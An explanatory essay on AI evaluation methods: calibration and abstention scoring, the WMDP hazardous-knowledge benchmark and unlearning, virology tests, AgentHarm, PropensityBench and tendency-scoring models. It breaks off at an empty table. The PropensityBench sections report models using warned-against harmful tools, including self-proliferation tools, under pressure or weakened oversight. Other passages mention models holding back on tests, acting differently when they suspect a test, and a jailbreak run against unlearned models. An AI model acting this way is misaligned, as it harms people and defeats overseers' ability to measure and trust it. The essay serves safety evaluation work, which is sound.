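A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. To distinguish knowledge from the tendency to guess, a tester has to record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

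Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 50 right. The second gets 48 right and 12 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 40. The first model's accuracy is two points higher, perhaps because of lucky guesses. But it gave a wrong answer every time it failed to give the right one, while the second did so in 12 of 52 cases, or 23%.

That percentage measures the tendency to guess better than the raw number of errors does, but it should appear next to accuracy, because a model that never answered anything would have a perfect 0%. It also depends somewhat on ability, because a model needs some sense of which of its answers are likely to be wrong to abstain at the right times.

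A tester can also make guessing costly. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, then a model that has a chance $p$ of being right expects to gain from answering only when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure. The tester has to tell the model the penalty, because otherwise a model that guesses may be following the rules of an ordinary exam.

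Another approach is to require an answer to every question and ask how confident the model is. Whoever deploys the model can then withhold answers below a chosen level of confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, suits this approach because it includes many questions that models can't answer. xAI asked its models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, sorted the responses into ten bands of confidence, and calculated

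$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m)^2},$$

where $n_m$ is the number of responses in band $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in 80 of its answers and gets 24 of them right, and is 50% confident in 20 others and gets 4 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 60 and 30 percentage points, and the root-mean-square calibration error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.36 + 0.2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.55$. If the deployer withheld every answer with confidence below 60%, users would still receive 80 answers, 56 of them wrong.

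Grok 4's error on this test was 0.58, even worse than in the example. For Grok 4.20, released in 2026, it was 0.19, or 0.26 when several agents worked on each question together. These figures measure overconfidence rather than how often a model would abstain, but a model that is usually sure of its wrong answers has little basis for abstaining.

Greater knowledge could explain part of the improvement. If a model always says it is 90% sure, its calibration error falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when its accuracy rises from 30% to 50%. RMS calibration error may therefore still depend on ability on a much harder test, despite its low correlation with accuracy on MMLU. xAI's card doesn't give accuracy on the same questions, which would help to separate the effects of knowledge and confidence. But a model that always says it is 90% sure would need an accuracy of about 71% to reach an error of 0.19, and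 according to the card, leading models still have low accuracy on the exam. Grok 4.20 has therefore probably become less confident in its wrong answers as well as more knowledgeable.

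## Reading dangerous-capability tests, which should follow capability

In a test of dangerous capability, a close relation with general capability suggests that the test is working.

### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public test of how to build weapons would help people build them, so the questions cover related material, such as research that precedes the dangerous knowledge or individual components of that knowledge.

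Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more specialists judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish.

Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy $a$ is

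$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

An accuracy of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing only about 20% of the answers, and 85% to knowing about 80%.

Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a fair proxy by testing two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after the researchers tried to remove the models' hazardous knowledge, which is encouraging, though two models are a small sample.

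Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps, so it isn't necessarily dangerous.

### Why accuracy should rise with capability

Ren and colleagues reversed the WMDP score so that higher means safer, then correlated it with general capability and training compute across their chat models.

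| Subject | Questions | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | 408 | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Cyber security | 1,987 | −86.0% | −85.7% |

More capable models nearly always answered more questions correctly, so the signs for raw accuracy are positive. This is expected because the biology questions draw on published research papers, and a model that learns more science from its training text will usually learn more of this science too. The test also requires the same skill at reading questions and ruling out wrong options as an ordinary exam.

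If WMDP accuracy were unrelated to capability across these models, something would probably be wrong with the test. The questions might have wrong answer keys, the scoring program might be losing valid answers, or all the models might be guessing. It is much less likely that the models that knew the most medicine had learned no more virology than the weakest ones.

This reasoning applies only if the models vary widely in ability and their developers haven't removed hazardous knowledge from the most capable ones. A strong relation to general capability doesn't prove that a test measures hazardous knowledge, since a test of plant biology would probably show one too. The comparison with the 122 withheld questions is better evidence on that point.

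### Diagnostic and hill-climbing benchmarks

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A diagnostic benchmark measures whether a model has reached some threshold of capability. A hill-climbing benchmark gives researchers a score to improve. Ren and colleagues say their analysis concerns the hill-climbing kind.

WMDP can serve either purpose. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use the model's accuracy on it as a diagnostic, and a close link with general capability isn't a problem because nobody is presenting the score as an achievement. The difficulty is choosing the threshold, since Li and colleagues don't name an accuracy above which a model becomes dangerous.

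Some developers compare a new model with existing ones instead. Meta tested its coding model, Code World Model, against three existing open-weight models and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase risk meaningfully beyond that baseline (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to judge the effect of one release, but the baseline rises as other developers publish more capable models. A model that would have been alarming one year can therefore seem unremarkable the next, even though its knowledge is no less dangerous.

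When researchers use WMDP for hill-climbing, they try to lower a model's accuracy without damaging its other abilities, so they need to test the same model before and after and report general scores as well. Li and colleagues tried an earlier removal method, SSD, on Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model. Its biology accuracy on WMDP fell from 65.5% to 55.2%, but its score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell further, from 58.5% to 41.5%, so SSD had mostly made the model less capable in general.

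### The apparent double standard

Ren and colleagues treat an 82.2% correlation with capability as a weakness in ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgment. Yet they accept a correlation of −87.5% for the biology part of WMDP and say that such benchmarks are generally "not prone to safetywashing". This looks like a double standard, because both tests depend on what a model knows and scores on both follow capability closely.

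The sign of the correlation partly justifies the difference. A developer that trains a larger model can expect a better ETHICS score and can advertise it as safety progress. But it can also expect a worse score on the reversed WMDP, and will have to do something else to improve that score, such as removing hazardous knowledge.

People usually cite WMDP scores as evidence of what a model knows, which is what the test measures, but some cite ETHICS scores as evidence of how a model tends to behave. Using ETHICS only as a test of moral knowledge would be just as acceptable as using WMDP to test knowledge.

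Still, a developer could mislead people with WMDP by presenting a weak model as a safe one. Before any knowledge was removed, Zephyr 7B got 34.5% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 23.7% for the larger Yi 34B. On the reversed scale, Zephyr looks about 11 points safer, although no one had done anything to make it safer.

Ren and colleagues are also inconsistent on one point. They criticise GPQA and QuALITY, two tests that researchers use to study the supervision of very capable models, for adding little to a general capability score. Those tests had correlations with capability of 77.7% and 88.8%. WMDP's are about as strong, so the same criticism fairly applies to it.

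### What WMDP adds to a general capability score

General capability predicts much of the variation in WMDP scores but not all of it, so a developer who reports only general capability could miss some differences between models. The correlation of 87.5% gives 0.77 when squared, which means the capability ranking accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the biology ranking. With only 26 models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nine tenths.

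A developer using WMDP as a diagnostic also needs to know how many questions a model answers correctly, which a rank correlation leaves out.

Separate subject scores can show differences that are obscured by a single general score. The table gives Meta's results for Code World Model and the three comparison models. Its tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, and Cybench, in which a model works as an agent on 40 hacking challenges. The Cybench column gives the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in ten attempts.

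| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | Virology test | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 27.3% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 23.8% | 25.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on biology, but Llama is 9 points ahead on cybersecurity. One general capability score for each model couldn't explain both results.

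The table also shows how much WMDP leaves out. Llama scored highest on WMDP's cyber security questions but solved the fewest Cybench hacking challenges (7), while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest and solved the most (11). That gap is only four challenges, so the reversal could be partly chance. On biology, Llama and gpt-oss-120b have almost identical WMDP scores but differ by 13 points on the virology test. When strong models answer most multiple-choice questions correctly, the questions no longer distinguish those models well, and none of the models has a low score that could be reassuring.

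### When a model falls below the trend

WMDP is most informative when a model's score differs from what its general capability would predict. To find such cases, a researcher can fit a line to the results of models with ordinary training and calculate each new model's departure from it:

$$r = a - (\alpha + \beta c).$$

Here $a$ is the model's WMDP accuracy, $c$ is its general capability score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slope of the line. Suppose the line predicts 80% and the model scores 60%. If other models usually score within 4 points of the line, the 20-point shortfall needs an explanation.

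The researcher can then check possible causes, starting with the cheapest:

1. Look for answer-format problems in the raw responses. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the instructions for three biology tests showed models where to put their answers with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing until the company changed it to ignore the sign. Meta had a similar problem with badly formatted answers from Llama 4 Maverick and Code World Model, and used a language model to extract the answers.
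2. Count refusals separately from wrong answers. On a set of advanced biology questions, Reflection AI's Beam refused 4.9% of the time and scored 37.9%. Leaving out the refusals raised its accuracy to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth among 13 models. The adjusted figure isn't automatically the fairer one, because each model may have refused different questions.
3. Find out whether the developer removed hazardous material from the training data. A general statement about safety filtering isn't enough. The filters that Reflection AI describes for Beam removed personal data and sexual content, among other things, and the company leaves filters designed for individual harms to future models.
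4. Find out whether the developer removed knowledge after training. Harmless neighbouring subjects can give a clue, because a model that does well in general biology but unusually badly in introductory virology may have had some knowledge removed.

A model may also hold back, answering worse than it could.

A score well below 25% points to refusals, lost answers or deliberate failure rather than ignorance. Refusing every question gives a score of zero, but an ignorant model that guesses should get about a quarter of the questions right. On a test of 1,273 biology questions, pure guessing would rarely score below about 22%.

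Li and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability as its next output. The model didn't have to write anything, which avoided refusals and format problems. Newer models often reason at length before answering, and they may do worse because this method doesn't let them do that.

Code World Model scored 5 to 8 points below the comparison models on WMDP biology. Meta saw no refusals from it on that test and had already corrected for badly formatted answers, so neither explains the gap. A simpler explanation is that Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and specialises in programming, while Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. Its score may therefore be what its general capability would predict. A lower score than other models departs from the trend between general capability and test scores only if those models have similar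 general capability.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. Another version of the WMDP paper, with 4,157 questions, describes one method in detail. Li and colleagues first recorded a model's activations, or hidden states, when a prompt described it as a novice in a hazardous subject and again when a prompt described it as an expert. The difference between the two gave them a direction, $h$, that represents lacking the knowledge. They then trained the model to reduce a combined error:

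$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_f) - (M_{\text{old}}(x_f) + c\,h)\rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_r) - M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}.$$

$M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ are the activations before and after training, $x_f$ is hazardous text and $x_r$ is ordinary text from Wikipedia. The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a novice's, and $c$ sets how far. The second term keeps its activations on ordinary text close to what they were before training, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

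| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

After allowing for guessing, the share of biology answers that Zephyr appeared to know fell from 54% to about 6%, while its average MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. But its scores fell sharply in the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material, introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders also use.

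A low score after unlearning could mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer shows it in its answers. Li and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answers from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated jailbreak on two questions. It succeeded against the original Yi 34B in under 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500. Two questions are very little evidence, though. The researchers also acknowledge that someone with an open-weight model's parameters can train it on the material again.

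*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that improves on these results, with lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than the method in the published version of Li and colleagues' paper. The comparison covers only two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr 7B.

A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. These models scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, with no notable loss on general benchmarks. They were also much more resistant to later attempts to teach them the material than models whose safeguards were added only after training. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects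 less when a model can search the web.

Both approaches can make a capable model score far below the trend for a good reason. To show that this has happened, a developer should publish WMDP and general scores for the same model with and without the removal. Comparing the new model with an older, weaker one would mix the effects of removing knowledge and increasing capability.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

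The Virology Capabilities Test is harder than WMDP and closer to practical work. Virologists wrote the questions, which cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A model that chose at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000, so guessing raises scores much less than on WMDP.

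Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that don't require images. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 52%. Human experts had scored 21.1%. Meta's figure of 23.8% for Code World Model comes from a set of 101 questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with Beam's.

The company scored refusals on this test as wrong answers and didn't count them separately, so the scores may understate some of the models' knowledge.

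The ranking differs from the one on a broader test of molecular biology. Kimi K3 came first on that test with 59.3% and Beam came eighth with 48.5%, but Beam was 1.6 points ahead of Kimi K3 on virology. This could mean that virology knowledge is partly distinct from general biology knowledge, in which case the specialised test adds information. However, 1.6 points is less than two questions out of 107, and even GLM-5.2's lead over Beam is only about five questions, so the models' order is much less certain than their large lead over the experts.

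Beam's results also differed between answering questions and carrying out tasks. It came first on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, though the top five models were within one point of each other. On two tests that required models to use software for multi-step DNA design, it came eleventh out of 13. Each of those tests had only ten DNA sequences, so the exact rank is uncertain. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with expert knowledge will carry out related tasks equally well.

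### From test scores to laboratory work

A model can also do well on knowledge tests without being much help to a person in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone, and had both groups attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

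If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. Those numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. A standard calculation puts the true effect between a loss of about 9 percentage points and a gain of about 6, and a gain that large would nearly double the completion rate.

The trial is still good evidence that a model's high score on a knowledge test doesn't prove a novice could do the work with its help. Novices may not know which questions to ask, may fail to recognise bad advice, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. None of these problems affects a model's score on a written test. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't settle how much the more capable models released since would help a novice.

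## Measuring a tendency when ability affects the score

Suppose testers give two agents the same harmful tasks. Agent A attempts 60% of them and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Agent B attempts only 15% but succeeds in 90% of them. The share of tasks that end in completed harm is

$$P(\text{harm completed}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

| Agent | Attempts | Succeeds when it attempts | Harm completed | Harm completed if success rose to 90% |
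|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 12% | 54% |
| B | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

A looks slightly safer than B when judged by completed harm, although it attempts harm four times as often. If its developer made it as competent as B without changing its tendencies, it would complete harm in more than half of the tasks. Someone deploying A today, with no change to its tools or skills, can reasonably care most about the 12% completion rate, but predicting how its successor will behave requires the 60% attempt rate.

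### Scoring attempts

AgentHarm's safety score depends only on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails at every step gets a perfect safety score. Wang and colleagues explain that the official software also records whether the agent refused, but this record isn't used in the score.

This may have helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 compared. But incompetence doesn't guarantee a good score. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on GPQA, the test of hard science questions (28.0% to 30.4%), yet its AgentHarm safety score was only 0.35, compared with Llama's 0.89.

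The most direct remedy is to score attempts separately from completions. Testers have to decide beforehand what counts as an attempt, such as sending a fraudulent email even if the address is wrong. Ability still affects this score, because an agent that fails at a step before the email won't make an attempt. Ability also matters because an agent that doesn't realise the email is fraudulent will send it without any tendency to commit fraud. Testers who want to measure tendency alone should therefore make the harm obvious to the agent.

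Testers can also give the agent harmless tasks that need the same steps as the harmful ones. If agent A completes 20% of the harmless tasks and 12% of the harmful ones, its estimated attempt rate on the harmful tasks is 12/20, or 60%. This assumes that it attempts every harmless task and that the harmful versions are no harder. The estimate is also noisy when the agent is incompetent. With 200 independent tasks of each kind, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 38% to 96% for A's attempt rate, but only 11% to 21% for B's.

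Another option is to use tasks so easy that ability hardly limits the result. If both agents succeeded in 95% of their attempts, they would complete 57% and about 14% of the harmful tasks, and the completion rate would be nearly as good a measure as a count of attempts. But an agent may behave differently on easy tasks than on the difficult ones that could do the most damage.

### Supplying the means of harm

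Very few models could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack unaided, which makes it hard to find out whether they would. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives models simulated tools that would do the harmful work for them, so a model only has to choose whether to use one.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cyber security, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission. Each scenario gives the model a legitimate task and two tools that could complete it, a safe one and one that uses a dangerous capability. The instructions name the harmful tool, describe the damage it would do and warn the model not to use it, so the model doesn't have to discover the danger itself.

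A run goes as follows:

1. The model receives its task and uses other tools to collect the information that the safe tool requires.
2. It calls the safe tool, which always returns an error. The message blames a fault elsewhere in the system, so that the model doesn't spend its time trying to correct its own call.
3. The model can retry, declare that it is giving up, or use the harmful tool, which requires no information.
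4. If the model gives up or uses all 12 of its turns, it receives a message that puts it under pressure to finish. There are up to 12 of these messages, each more forceful than the last.
5. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or has been through every level of pressure.

Each run applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model's own survival, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. The paper calls weaker oversight "evaluation awareness", but it involves telling the model that it is unlikely to be caught, not measuring whether it suspects a test. With deadlines, for example, the time remaining shrinks from over six months to under an hour. The senders also become more senior, from automated notifications up to executives and board members. Combining every scenario with every kind of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

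The main score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four subjects. A lower score is safer. The table gives results for eight of the 12 models. The last column gives the scores when the harmful tool has an innocuous name, such as one about enabling direct access to logs rather than forcing an escalation of privileges. The tool's function and the warning stay the same.

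| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, innocuous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
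| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B got a good safety score on AgentHarm but a bad one on PropensityBench, where causing harm took little skill. We would expect this if incompetence had improved its AgentHarm score. It doesn't prove that, because AgentHarm gives the agent a harmful task, while PropensityBench gives it a legitimate task with a harmful shortcut.

Ignorance of the rules explains little of the misuse. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. The answer was already in the instructions, so the question mostly checks whether the models had read them, but that is enough to show they had the relevant information.

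The effect of the innocuous names is harder to interpret. Sehwag and colleagues attribute it to shallow alignment, meaning that models react more to alarming words than to consequences. Their finding supports this, since only the name changed. But a model also needs some ability to track a warning through a long exchange and apply it to a tool whose name doesn't repeat it. Part of the increase could therefore come from difficulty applying the warning rather than greater willingness to do harm.

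Ability could also bias the main score, in the opposite direction from the bias in AgentHarm. The safe tool needs information that the model must gather over several steps, while the harmful one works with a single call. A model that struggles with the longer procedure may use the harmful tool because it is easier, and its lack of ability would then be scored as a harmful tendency. Consistent with this, the two 8-billion-parameter models had the highest scores without pressure. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, scored almost as high as Llama 3.1 8B. Llama also called the safe tool about four times on average before using the harmful one, so it had not just overlooked the safe option.

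### How much of the increase comes from pressure?

A model under pressure also gets more opportunities to use the harmful tool. There are up to 13 levels, counting the one without pressure, and a single use at any of them counts. If a model had the same independent chance $q$ of using the tool at each level, its chance of using it at least once would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{13}.$$

GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had that same chance on each of 13 independent tries, it would use the tool at least once in 46.5% of scenarios, almost exactly the measured 46.1%. The same calculation gives 25% for o3, well above the measured 10.5%, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the measured 77.8%.

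The calculation is crude because some scenarios are more tempting than others, and a model that resists one for a while may keep resisting. It shows that repeated opportunity alone could produce an increase as large as GPT-4o's, but repeated opportunity can't easily explain the increase for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A control run with 12 neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would better separate the effect of pressure from that of repeated opportunity. It would also account for any effect of the safe tool failing throughout the test.

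### Whether more capable models chose differently

Sehwag and colleagues compared the results with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They report a correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that general capability is largely separate from safety. In the text, the correlation is between the rating and safety, but in the plot's caption it is between the rating and the harm score. It is unclear, then, whether higher-rated models tended to be slightly safer or slightly more harmful, though the correlation is weak either way.

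Twelve models are too few to support so strong a conclusion. If we take the correlation as positive, a standard 95% range runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so a fairly strong relation in either direction is still possible. LMArena ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, because voters may reward a reply's style or friendliness. It is safer to conclude that some highly rated models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved badly on this test, and that a high rating does not guarantee restraint.

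### What simulated tools can reveal

A language model receives a tool's description and results as text whether or not the tool is real. If the model has no reason to suspect a simulation, its choice of a harmful tool is good evidence of what it would do in a similar real situation. Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous with real tools, such as whether a model abstains from synthesising a nerve agent when given the means.

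However, the situation must be believable. In these runs, one tool keeps failing for no fixable reason, a forbidden alternative remains available, and increasingly senior people write to demand results. A model might infer that the situation is artificial, and then behave more cautiously to pass the test or less cautiously because no harm can follow. It is therefore hard to predict whether the measured tendency will be too low or too high.

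Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers with relevant degrees judge the scenarios' realism and coherence, and removed scenarios the reviewers flagged as incoherent. But a scenario that seems plausible to a chemist may still contain patterns that a model associates with tests. The language models that generated the scenarios included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also tested. The results show no obvious bias towards these two models, since o3 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, but testing with scenarios from unrelated sources would be a useful check.

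Giving the model the harmful capability as a single tool also removes many of the points where it could stop. An agent that had to plan an attack, write the code and find a target might reconsider at any stage. But companies do give agents powerful tools that work with one call, and the simulation is much more realistic for those agents.

For these reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0% is not an estimate of how often it would cause harm in ordinary use, where safe tools usually work and few people send it 12 escalating demands. Comparisons within the benchmark are more trustworthy. When a model uses a tool far more often after the tool is renamed, the model's ability has not changed, and any general suspicion that the scenario is simulated should affect its behavior under both names.

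The results also vary too much between subjects for one number to describe a model's tendency. With the harmful name, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of biological scenarios and 31.3% of cyber security ones. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models know more about computing and so recognise shortcuts more readily there. But the shortcut is explicit and equally easy to use in every subject, so differences in safety training seem at least as likely an explanation.

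Testers could learn more about real conduct by giving models working but low-stakes tools in a sealed environment and checking whether the models that misuse simulated tools also misuse the working ones. Even modest agreement between the two rankings of models would strengthen the case for testing with simulated tools.

### The ability model and the two-sided model

PropensityBench controls for ability through the design of its tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do the same, and they also use a two-sided formula that places a tendency on a numerical scale and accounts for how strongly each item tests it.

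Their starting point, the two-parameter logistic model of ability, gives a success probability of $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$. It takes its name from the item's two parameters, the difficulty $b$ and the slope $a$, while $\theta$ is the AI model's ability and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In the two-sided model, $\theta$ is the strength of a tendency, and an ideal band from $b_l$ to $b_u$ replaces the difficulty. The full version is

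$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r = \frac{b_u - b_l}{2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1.$$

Half the width of the band is $r$, and $a'$ is the slope after an adjustment that makes it steeper for narrow bands.

The researchers steepened the slope and added the denominator because multiplying two curves works poorly for narrow bands. With a slope of 1 and a band from 0 to 1, the product would peak at 39%, so even a model with the ideal tendency would usually fail. Dividing by $\sigma(a'r)^2$ raises the peak to 100%. The steeper slope keeps success close to 50% at both limits, which preserves the meaning that difficulty has in the ability model.

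Suppose an item has a band from −2 to 4 and a basic slope of 1, and a model has a tendency of −1.5. The band is 6 wide, so $r = 3$ and

$$a' = 1 + e^{1/3} - 1 \approx 1.396.$$

The three parts of the formula are

$$\sigma(1.396 \times 0.5) \approx 0.668, \qquad \sigma(1.396 \times 5.5) \approx 0.9995, \qquad \sigma(1.396 \times 3)^2 \approx 0.970.$$

The probability of success is therefore $0.668 \times 0.9995 / 0.970 \approx 0.69$. The model is inside the band but close to its lower edge, so it succeeds more often than not.

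To recover the ability model, let the upper limit $b_u$ grow without end while everything else stays fixed. The half-width $r$ grows with it, so $e^{1/r}$ approaches 1 and the adjusted slope $a'$ returns to $a$. The second factor on top approaches 1, because no tendency is too strong any more. The denominator also approaches 1. What remains is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big),$$

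which is the ability model with the lower limit as the difficulty. In the example, success becomes $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. It falls slightly from 0.69 because the slope is no longer adjusted for a finite band. Much larger differences appear when the tendency is strong:

| Tendency | Success with band −2 to 4 | Success with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
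| −1.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.52 | Over 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.06 | Over 0.99 |

Removing the lower limit instead leaves a curve that only falls. That would suit a tendency that is harmful for the task in any amount, such as willingness to betray a user.

One formula can cover both abilities and tendencies, but it can't show which of them a test measures. A test of caution containing only items with no upper limit would have the same rising curve as a test of arithmetic. Researchers need an argument or an experiment to establish what $\theta$ represents.

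### Estimating a tendency from answers

One test item offers a scientist $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the $500 is the best choice. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the item has a band from −1 to +3. Only a model that strongly seeks risk should choose the gamble, and no model should choose the $400.

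GPT-4.1 assigned the bands by following written descriptions of each level from −3 to +3. Given the bands and a model's answers, the researchers find the tendency that makes those answers most probable. They do this by maximising

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \Big[y_i \log p_i(\theta) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_i(\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_i(\theta)$ is the success probability that the formula gives for item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeded on that item and 0 if it failed. Roughly, if a model succeeds on items whose bands extend to +2 but fails when they stop at +1, its tendency probably lies between 1 and 2.

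The estimate depends on the items being easy. If a model failed because it couldn't do the arithmetic, testers using the formula would mistake its failure for a tendency outside the band. Options like the certain $400 provide a partial check, since a model that often chose them would probably be confused rather than biased. Testers can also present the same calculation without risk, which is another use of matched harmless tasks.

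A model's answers can also be insufficient to estimate its tendency. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the strongest instruction not to answer beyond its knowledge, they estimated its tendency at −13.68, with an error of about 393, on a scale from −3 to +3. They treat this as a failed estimate. Presumably any sufficiently low number would have fitted the answers almost equally well.

### Testing the model's predictions

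Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave their twelve models graded instructions for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). They used 1,412 items in all. For most combinations of model and tendency, the instructed level correlated with the measured level at 0.9 or more, but for one Nemotron model on introversion the correlation was only 0.12.

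This part of the study gives the best evidence that tendency affects performance, because a model's ability stays the same while the instructions change. But the instructions can be blunt. The instruction for strong risk aversion is to prefer the safer option even when the risky one has a higher expected value. Results that closely match the instructions therefore also reflect how well models follow them.

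The researchers then tested whether information about tendencies helps predict success on other questions. They trained a statistical predictor on descriptions of how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities, and compared it with one that also received the question's tendency bands. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

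The study began with 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model had to decide whether to answer at all. This should favour a measure of ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond what one knows. Across nine models at three instructed levels, adding that measure raised AUROC by about 0.02 on average, from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70.

A broader test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed with these tendencies in mind, including questions from the SAT, the American law school admission test and a civil service exam. It used a different set of twelve models and left out the preference for red or blue.

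| Questions to predict | Average gain in AUROC | p-value | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
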